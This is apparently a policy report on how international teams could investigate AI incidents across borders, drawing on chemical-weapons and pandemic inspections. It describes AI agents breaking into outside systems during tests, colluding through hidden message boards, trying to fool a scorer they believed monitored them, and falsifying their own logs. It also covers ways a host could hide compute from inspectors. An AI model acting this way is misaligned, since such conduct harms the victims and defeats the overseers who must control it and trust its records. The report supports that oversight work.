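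A notice on this channel would tell the other government that something had happened, but a visit would still require the host's express consent. Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and limited to communication, partly so that neither government has to make enforceable commitments. This is sensible, because governments would probably report fewer incidents if every report led to a demand for inspectors. Trump also showed little interest in giving China more access. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the September summit, referring to the American lead in AI.

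Suppose a Chinese company's agent shuts down a hospital in Ohio, and Beijing tells Washington within an hour that it was an accident. American investigators would know which company to ask about, but would still need China's permission to visit its offices in Hangzhou. They would also have only Beijing's word that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A joint visit could help provide that assurance, so a working channel between governments might make them want more visits.

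### Deciding whether an incident needs a team

Most AI incidents do not justify an international mission, so someone has to decide which ones do. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues propose a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts incidents into three categories: "escalate" (the incident needs international coordination), "alert" (countries should share information or offer support) and "discard" (it needs no international response).

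| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even without confirmed harm |
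| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? | Severe harm counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need several countries? | Escalate if the harm is also severe; otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts as a separate reason for concern |
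| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Alert |

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. They escalated five: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two others led to an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. They discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI.

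The flowchart worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear AI cause. It had more trouble with harm that builds up over time. Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but each image alone fell below the severity threshold, so the incident escalated only after the researchers grouped the images under criterion 4. Gomez and colleagues report that both the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated on severity, but that neither reached "severe" in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. A stricter assessor might have left both at "alert". The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the test is better evidence of where the definitions fail than of how accurate the flowchart is.

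The test also exposed weaknesses in existing law. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, mostly require confirmed harm before a developer has to report. Under SB 53, a leak of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Both laws treat incidents separately, and neither handles continuing harms well, because their rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test, while others are very high, such as SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's digital rules for banks set more practical thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

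The rule about confirmed harm matters most for a visiting team. The affected state may need the developer's records to find out whether there was any harm, and the developer might delete them before harm is confirmed.

The flowchart could lead to two outcomes for the Medicare breach. If an agent that breaks into a government website during an internal test counts as a loss of developer control, criterion 3 escalates the incident immediately. If not, the incident probably did too little harm to be escalated, and Australia would get an alert. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, within weeks of the Medicare breach, and an assessor who grouped the two incidents under criterion 4 might reach a higher severity.

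Who classifies the incident could therefore decide whether a request goes ahead. A host that classifies its own company's incident has a reason to choose "alert". An agreement could let the affected state classify the incident as well, and allow either country's decision to escalate to start a request. The host would lose little, since it could still negotiate or refuse the visit.

### Who directs the helpers

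An affected state that wants a team has to ask for one or accept an offer. The Assistance Convention, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful model because it sets out how to do this and who is then in charge. It has 131 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. A state can ask another party or the IAEA for help, and should specify what it needs. The states it asks must promptly decide whether they can help and on what terms.

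Unless the two states agree otherwise, the requesting state directs and supervises the help on its territory. The assisting state, in consultation with the requesting state, names someone to keep immediate control of its people and equipment. If French radiation specialists went to Romania, for example, Romanian officials would decide which towns to survey, and a French team leader would assign the specialists their tasks.

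This would work well for foreign experts who came to Canberra to examine the Medicare server, but not for a team in San Francisco. Although a state can ask for help under the convention even if the accident began elsewhere, the rule on direction is written for helpers who work in the country that asked for them. If Australia asked for a team to examine OpenAI's records, Australia would be the requesting state and the United States the host. The convention would give Australia no authority in California, and it would not put the United States in charge either, because the United States had not asked for help.

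If an AI agreement put the host in charge of the investigation, the host could steer investigators away from evidence that embarrassed its own company. The OPCW's 2018 visit to Salisbury offers a better way to divide responsibilities. Britain hosted the team and told it what British scientists had found, but the team worked independently of the police investigation and no government took part in its technical work, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The host of an AI investigation could likewise control entry, safety and security, while the team leader chose the questions and tests.

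### Terms of reference: Syria in 2013

Even a host that requests a mission can spend months negotiating over what the mission may investigate. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo. France and Britain asked the UN to investigate other sites too, and the Secretary-General told Syria that he had to consider every credible allegation. The mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), gives the dates.

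| Date in 2013 | Event | Days since request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Syria requests an investigation | 0 |
| 21 March | The Secretary-General sets up the mission | 1 |
| 26 March | He appoints its head, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström | 6 |
| 2 April | The team assembles in The Hague | 13 |
| 7 April | An advance team moves to Cyprus | 18 |
| 12 May | The advance team leaves Cyprus, still without an agreement | 53 |
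| 24–25 July | Sellström and the UN's disarmament chief negotiate in Damascus | 126–127 |
| 13–14 August | An exchange of letters settles the terms | 146–147 |
| 18 August | The team arrives in Damascus | 151 |
| 26 August | It begins work on a new attack, in the Ghouta area | 159 |

The UN needed only 13 days to assemble a team. Settling the terms took up most of the other 138 days before the team reached Damascus, so a roster that sped up assembly would have made almost no difference.

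The delay destroyed evidence. When the mission resumed its work on Khan Al Asal in September, fighting made a visit too dangerous, and the investigators judged that samples from the site would have negligible value after six months. They interviewed survivors and emergency workers whom the government brought to Damascus, and studied hospital records. From these, they concluded that a chemical from the organophosphorus group, which includes nerve agents, had caused the mass poisoning. In an AI investigation, engineers might similarly remember what happened long after the detailed logs were gone.

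While it waited, the mission also collected evidence in Turkey, for which the UN needed Turkey's cooperation but not Syria's. In June and July its members interviewed witnesses there and observed the autopsy of a woman who had died after an alleged attack in the Syrian town of Saraqueb. Samples from her body showed signs of the nerve agent sarin.

An AI agreement could avoid much of the argument by including standard terms of reference. By default, these could cover the incident named in the request and any others with the same suspected cause. The team could start work under the standard terms while the parties negotiated any changes.

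### Status agreements: Britain and Russia

Britain and Russia each asked the OPCW for technical assistance under the same provision of the Chemical Weapons Convention after a poisoning on its own territory. Only Britain received a visit.

The Salisbury poisoning took place on 4 March 2018, and the United Kingdom circulated its letter of request on 16 March. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), an advance team arrived on 19 March and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. The OPCW issued its summary on 12 April, 39 days after the poisoning. The United Kingdom made a second request on 13 July, after two more people had fallen ill in nearby Amesbury. The OPCW sent a team, which had finished its initial work and gone home by 18 July (OPCW, 2018).

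Russia made its request on 1 October 2020, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) replied the next day that it could send experts at short notice. The two sides then exchanged letters, which the OPCW (2020) published, and failed to settle three points:

- **Immunities.** The OPCW wanted an agreement to protect its staff. Russia replied that OPCW inspectors had visited safely for years. But the OPCW said their existing immunities covered only inspections of the chemical industry and of weapons destruction.
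- **Navalny's consent.** The OPCW required his permission before it would look at his medical records and samples. Russia said that its criminal procedure code allowed investigators to proceed without it.
- **Analysis.** Russia wanted its specialists to study the remaining samples jointly with the OPCW at a laboratory in St Petersburg. The OPCW insisted on sending them to its own designated laboratories.

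Russia wanted the visit to take place by 11 December. On 9 December the OPCW wrote that it could deploy immediately if Russia met its conditions. The correspondence continued until March 2021, but the visit never happened. In October 2021, 45 countries asked Russia why it had not accepted the standard procedures, and Russia responded two days later with its own diplomatic protest, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry (2021).

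Russia complained that the OPCW had treated Britain and Germany more favourably, but the letters do not support this on the main points. Both countries had signed immunities agreements, and the OPCW had not analysed samples jointly with either. Russia may have sincerely wanted a visit, but only on terms that would have given its own specialists a part in producing the result. An invitation is therefore weak evidence that a host will admit a team.

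The OPCW still obtained medical evidence, because Navalny was by then in a Berlin hospital. Germany asked for assistance on 4 September 2020, and the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) appeared 32 days later. But a visit to Berlin could not show where or how someone had poisoned him in Russia. Investigators of an AI incident could have the same problem if they examined a victim's server in one country while the AI agent's instructions remained in another.

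All three disputes could arise in AI. An analyst who copies a developer's files in California might face a lawsuit over trade secrets, and would want immunity for official acts. The developer's logs might contain private conversations with customers who never agreed to share them with a foreign team. The developer might insist that its own engineers take part in the analysis. If states settled these points in a standing agreement, they would not have to negotiate them during an incident. The Chemical Weapons Convention already settles immunities for routine inspections, and Russia's case shows the disputes that can arise when a different kind of visit falls outside the standing rules.

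### Visas, equipment and arrival

Under the Assistance Convention, the requesting state must make it easier for the people it has accepted, and their equipment, to enter, stay and leave. It must also protect the equipment from seizure. Other members should try to help the team pass through their territory. Members can opt out of the immunities for people and equipment, so a sending body would have to check which immunities each host had accepted.

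An AI team would carry little more than laptops and storage drives, but customs officers might want to search encrypted drives on the way in, and export officials might object to copied logs on the way out. The Salisbury team took its sealed samples to a laboratory in the Netherlands on the last day of its visit. If an AI team could not take its copies out of the host country, it would have to do all its analysis there, on visas that might last only a few weeks. The status agreement should therefore cover what the team may take home.

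Permission to enter a country may also not cover the site where the evidence is. The UN team was already in Damascus on 21 August 2013, when a much larger chemical attack hit the Ghouta suburbs. Its permission covered three other sites, so the UN had to formally request access from the government, according to InDaily's *Syria asked to authorise UN probe* (2013). Syria agreed on 25 August, and the team began work the next day during a daily five-hour ceasefire, which also required arrangements with opposition forces. Starting work at the site took five days, even though the team was already in the city and the attack had drawn worldwide attention.

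An AI team could lose time in the same way if it arrived at a developer's office and learned that the relevant machines were in another state, in a data centre run by another firm. Its permission should cover any site in the host country that holds evidence of the incident. The developer could list those sites, and the firms that run them, before the team leaves home.

### What cannot wait for a team

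AI incidents can be over before any of these procedures begin. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August, so the start of the intrusion, its detection and its disclosure all fell within two months at most. The UN team reached Damascus about five months after Syria's request. Britain's timetable in 2018 was much faster, but even a team that arrives three days after a request is too late to stop an agent that is already inside another company's computers.

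The developer has to do that itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental losses of control from those in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. For accidents, he recommends automatic "circuit breakers", set up in advance like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends increasingly drastic measures that officials authorise one by one. His framework is about catastrophes, which the Medicare breach was not, but the same division applies to smaller incidents. Nobody will have time to seek a foreign government's consent for a step that has to happen within minutes.

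| Task | Deadline | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and cut off its access | Minutes | Automatic controls at the developer |
| Preserve logs, the model version and staff messages | Minutes | A standing legal duty on the developer |
| Tell the affected state | Hours | Contact points that are open at all hours |
| Explain what the agent did | Days | Video briefings and remote access to selected records |
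| Settle immunities, visas, export licences and standard terms | Before any incident | Agreements between governments |
| Interview staff privately and check records against the machines | Weeks | A team on site |
| Check that no copies of the agent are still running | Before the developer restarts it | Remote checks first, then a team if doubts remain |

The last task comes from Gruetzemacher's warning that lifting containment too early brings the original danger back, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. A developer that wants to restart a valuable system would have good reason to let outsiders check quickly.

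Log preservation has to start before anyone requests a team, and preferably before anyone detects a problem. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach would have disappeared in mid-July, almost four weeks before the company is known to have documented it. With a 90-day limit, a log that nobody had set aside would have lasted until 16 September, one day after Australian staff confirmed the flaw. Keeping every log for a year could be expensive for a company with billions of agent runs, but the company could keep full records only for agents with internet access and shorter summaries for the rest.

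The developer could also send an outside body a cryptographic hash of each preserved file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The team could later use the hash to confirm that the file was still the same. The host would have little reason to object, because the hash would reveal nothing about the file's contents. A similar check would have helped the UN mission in Syria, which received French and Russian reports of sarin in samples from two sites but could not verify who had handled the samples. However, a hash cannot show that a log was accurate when the developer saved it, or that the developer saved every relevant log. To check that, someone has to compare the files with the machines that produced them and question the engineers, which can usually wait until a team arrives.

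## What may the team see once it is admitted?

A developer's offices and data centres hold many secrets. Most are irrelevant to any one investigation, and the host has good reason to keep those from a foreign team. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this through managed access, which lets the host shield unrelated secrets as long as it still helps inspectors answer their question.

### Managed access in the chemical convention

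Under Part X of the convention's verification annex, the inspectors and the host negotiate on site where the team will go and what it will do there, including whether it will take samples. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

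The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a building, instead of seeing them all. Because the inspectors choose, the host cannot steer them away from the ones it wants to hide. Suppose a factory has 40 similar rooms and uses four of them for illegal work. Inspectors who pick 10 rooms at random have a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four, and if they pick 20, the chance rises to 95%.

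In return, a host that has covered a machine must make every reasonable effort to show that the machine is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the shroud or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. The team has 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more. States have tried these rules only in exercises.

An AI treaty could copy most of this, but not the host's right to cover computers and log them off. Chemical inspectors can usually do without the computers because the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, whereas an AI developer's computers hold nearly all the evidence.

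### What an AI team would ask for

| Item | Question it answers | Secret it exposes | Possible substitute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Is this the model that caused the incident, and what else might it do? | The entire model | Tests on the developer's machines | In use, but the team has to trust the machines |
| Agent logs | What did the agent do, and why? | Customers' data, and reasoning that rivals could learn from | Reading and searching the logs on site | In use |
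| Training logs | How much computing power did a training run use? | The training recipe | Repeating randomly chosen parts of the run | Proposal |
| Code | What could the agent reach, and which safeguards were on? | Years of engineering work | Reading selected files on a computer with no network connection | Possible now |
| Chips | How much computing power does the site have? | Capacity and layout | Counting chips in racks that the team picks at random | Possible now |
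| Power records | When were the chips busy? | Customer demand and spare capacity | Daily totals for each hall | Possible now, but a weak guide to what the chips were doing |
| Staff interviews | What have the records left out? | Anything the employee knows | Interviews limited to agreed topics | Possible now |

The weights are the most valuable item on the list, but a team rarely needs a copy. To find out whether an agent would break into a government website again, the team can run the model in a test environment on the developer's machines. It is harder to prove that the developer has supplied the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. It could confirm that the weights under test are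 those the developer trained or released. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but a well-resourced government may still be able to tamper with them.

Seeing the code can help a team get small details right. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried hard to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had apparently never built that check. An investigator who knew only what the agents believed would have misunderstood the test, and a few pages of the scoring code would have corrected the mistake. American courts already handle this kind of access in patent disputes, where the other side's experts often read source code on an isolated computer and may print only a limited number of pages.

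Counting chips is easier for the host to accept, since a chip's serial number doesn't reveal anything about the model it trained. But for the same reason, a count can only show what a data centre was able to do. Power records also show when it was busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell training from other work by power use alone if a government was trying to deceive them. A temporary look at the code would help, because inspectors could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

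### Access as a substitute for technology

Researchers hope that better hardware will eventually let inspectors see less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement on large-scale AI. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

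The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. How well they would work is unclear, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how well they lie. The hardware methods could eventually give much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. Many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested. The hardware methods would also be of little use in a case like the Medicare breach, because the proposals cover work on thousands of chips over several months.

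Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. One of the more practical ideas is to limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer customers' text queries, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to visit and monitor the machines but not see any code.

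They also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Chips that report their own location would need better security first, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A government that signed an AI agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive visits than one that signed after the technology was developed, which gives a host that dislikes inspectors a reason to fund the research.

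### What METR saw at OpenAI

The best recent example of outsiders examining an AI incident from inside a developer is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and the terms they worked under. Two of the investigators were METR staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

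OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The questions covered 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also excluded two closely related events: agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

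The team could not query the main model behind the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for data. It also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

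The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the scorer worked than for the answers to their tasks. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's servers alone.

The first set of records was too narrow. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. The investigators realised only then that "PHASEONE", which they had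 taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To test whether the larger set was complete, they also picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in it for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. This test is similar to letting inspectors choose which rooms to see, and it works even when the developer has assembled the evidence.

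OpenAI and the investigators used something close to managed access for another part of the data. The message board was part of a store of about 20 million entries, and the investigators worked directly with only the 1.2 million that followed the agents' naming convention for messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, which did not look like deliberate communication. An international team could use the same arrangement for logs that contain customers' conversations.

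However, the agents had falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. A hash would not expose this kind of falsification, so investigators need to compare the log with a second record, such as the message board or the victim's server.

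The volume of data was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that took time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators admitted that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. An international team should bring its own analysis model, or at least check a sample of the results with a model from another company. It would need the host's agreement to install a model on the developer's network, and enough money to run it. The investigators' credits covered six days, so a similar effort would cost about $67,000 a day.

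### What developers have agreed to since

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff much broader access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for a few forbidden categories.

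OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

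| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | Transluce at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
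| Limits on access | No use of the main model or direct search of systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Control over the report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

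METR's new assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

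The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal after an incident. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If METR had worked under Transluce's terms in August, it could have published very little of what it found. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful check on the company's managers, but it does not help Hugging Face or Australia.

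Redaction is easier to accept when readers know about it. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, without revealing what they hide. Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. An international team should insist on the same right, which would hardly burden an honest developer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which goes further in one respect, the host can ask the inspectors' organisation not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the organisation's own staff can still use it.

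CNA reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. An international body that accepted those terms would let the developer block publication of the body's findings.

Developers also want time to fix problems before findings are published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this. Such a delay is reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. But an affected state may need to know immediately whether an agent has reached its other systems. The team could give that state a confidential report at once and publish later.

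### Talking to staff

The biggest dispute over the November agreements concerns interviews. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

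Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be wrong or know only some of the facts, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an awkward statement counts as evidence. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Employees may still be cautious about talking to assessors. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's August report, ostensibly over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues will probably think carefully before they speak to an assessor.

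METR has called on developers to allow private interviews with staff. An AI agreement should also allow them, protect staff from retaliation, and let the team choose whom it interviews. To guard trade secrets, the parties could agree on the topics in advance and let the employee refuse questions outside them. The developer's lawyer could wait in the next room to advise whether a question is allowed.

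All of these terms come from private contracts. OpenAI says its agreements support commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but neither those commitments nor METR's desk at Anthropic gives an international body any rights. The developers chose the evaluators and can decline to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. An international inspector with a treaty right to return would not have to consider whether a harsh report might prevent future visits.

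### Wuhan, 2021: entry without the raw data

A state can admit a team and still withhold the data the team most wants. In January 2021, international experts convened by WHO arrived in Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19 with Chinese scientists. There were 17 experts on each side. The visit lasted four weeks, and the foreign members spent the first two in quarantine, working by video. They later visited hospitals, the Huanan seafood market and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

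Chinese scientists did most of the initial research, under terms of reference that WHO and China had agreed in 2020. Before the visit, they had searched about 76,000 medical records from October and November 2019 for signs of earlier cases. They found 92 possible cases and concluded that none was COVID-19. The foreign experts could question the method but could not repeat the search on the original records.

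They also asked for anonymised patient-by-patient data on 174 known cases from December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they received a summary instead. With the full data, they could have looked for patterns that the summary might have missed, such as shared contacts. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, confirmed when the report came out in March that the team had described difficulty getting raw data. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that Chinese law barred some data from leaving the country or being photographed, but that the experts had been able to look at it together in Wuhan. Some other foreign members said that their Chinese colleagues had been open with them.

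Letting visitors view data without copying it can be a fair compromise, and much of METR's work at OpenAI followed that pattern. Unlike the experts in Wuhan, METR could run its own searches on the transcripts, and when it said the selection was too narrow, OpenAI supplied more. No treaty obliged China to offer the Wuhan experts another way of answering their question. The resulting report satisfied few people. It judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but Tedros himself said on the day of its release that this possibility needed further investigation.

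An AI team could be in the same position if it accepted a developer's summary of what an agent had done. Its terms of reference should therefore list the raw records it will examine, let it choose its own samples, and require the developer to keep any records it does not hand over.

### Did a training run exceed the limit?

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), and a team has to find out whether a company has broken it. The company's data centre has 10,000 chips. Over the past 90 days, this adds up to 900,000 chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day. The company declares this use:

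| Declared use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| One training run on 5,000 chips for 50 days | 250,000 |
| Answering customers' queries | 600,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 50,000 |
| Total | 900,000 |

Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company says it achieved 40% of that. At that rate, one chip-day is 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The declared run used 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 14% below the limit. Reaching the limit would take about 289,000 chip-days.

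The team should start with the least intrusive check, counting the chips and confirming when the company installed them. If it found only 2,000, it could stop there at this site, because 2,000 chips could not reach the limit in 90 days even at 60% efficiency. If it found 10,000, the count alone could not show that the company stayed under the limit. The team would then have to establish whether the declared run was as the company described it and whether the other chips were used for something undeclared. Baker and colleagues also separate these two questions.

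To break the limit by secretly extending the declared run, the company would have had to hide about 39,000 more chip-days among the 650,000 it attributes to customers, idleness and repairs. That is 6% of them. If the team picks chip-days at random and recognises every false entry it sees, 48 checks give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 74 give it 99%. If it recognises only half of the false entries, it needs 98 checks to reach 95%.

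What the team sees in each check depends on the declared use. For chips declared idle, power records are enough, since a chip that is training a model draws far more electricity than an idle one. For chips declared to be answering customers, the team could look at records of network traffic, because a large training run needs much more data to pass between groups of chips. The company could also repeat a few queries on its own machines and show that the answers match its records, without letting the team read either. All these checks depend on records that the company made before it knew which days the team would pick, so it should have sent an outside body a hash of each day's records at the time.

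The declared run is harder to check. The team cannot simply accept the efficiency figure of 40%, because at just over 46% the same 250,000 chip-days would have broken the limit even with nothing hidden. A common way to estimate the operations in a training run is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A model with 144 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 144 billion × 10 trillion = 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the declaration. But the size of a model is part of its architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR.

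The company could repeat parts of the training run so that the team could estimate the total number of operations without seeing the model's weights, training data or size. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The team would pick several of these copies at random, and the company would retrain the model from each one to the next saved copy while a program that both sides had examined counted the operations. The program would report only the count and whether the result matched the saved copy.

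This last method is still a proposal. Small differences in how chips carry out calculations can give an honest repeat a slightly different result, and a company that controls the machines could rig the count. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the repeats in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". Until such a centre exists, the team would probably have to read the relevant training code on site, learn the size of the model under a confidentiality agreement, and interview several engineers separately about how long the run lasted and how efficient it was. It would still not need to copy the weights or read customers' conversations.

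Even then, the team would have checked only one data centre. Companies can increasingly spread a training run across several sites, each of which might look harmless by itself. If the saved copies show that the model arrived partly trained, or left before training finished, the team would have to ask for access to another site, which may be in a different country.

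## What happens when a host refuses, delays or withdraws consent?

A host that doesn't want a team can refuse the first request, obstruct the team after admitting it, withdraw its permission, or leave the treaty that requires inspections. These four acts have different legal effects. A host that has promised nothing can refuse without breaking any rule, so the US breached no treaty when it blocked British testing in 2026. If a host has promised access by treaty, it usually breaches that treaty by refusing, but it may be able to leave the treaty lawfully after giving notice.

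| Act | Is it lawful? | Notice | What the team keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a first request | Yes, unless a treaty obliges the host to admit the team | None | Whatever it can find elsewhere |
| Obstructing an admitted team | Usually not, though some treaties allow particular steps, such as rejecting inspectors | None | Everything it has collected so far |
| Ending permission | Yes for a one-off invitation; usually not if a treaty guarantees access | Whatever the parties agreed, or a reasonable time to leave | Its findings, and any copies its terms allow it to take |
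| Leaving the treaty | Yes, if the treaty allows it and the host follows the procedure | Three months for the nuclear treaty, 90 days for the chemical one, 12 months in both MIRI drafts | Claims about earlier breaches, and rights under any separate agreement |

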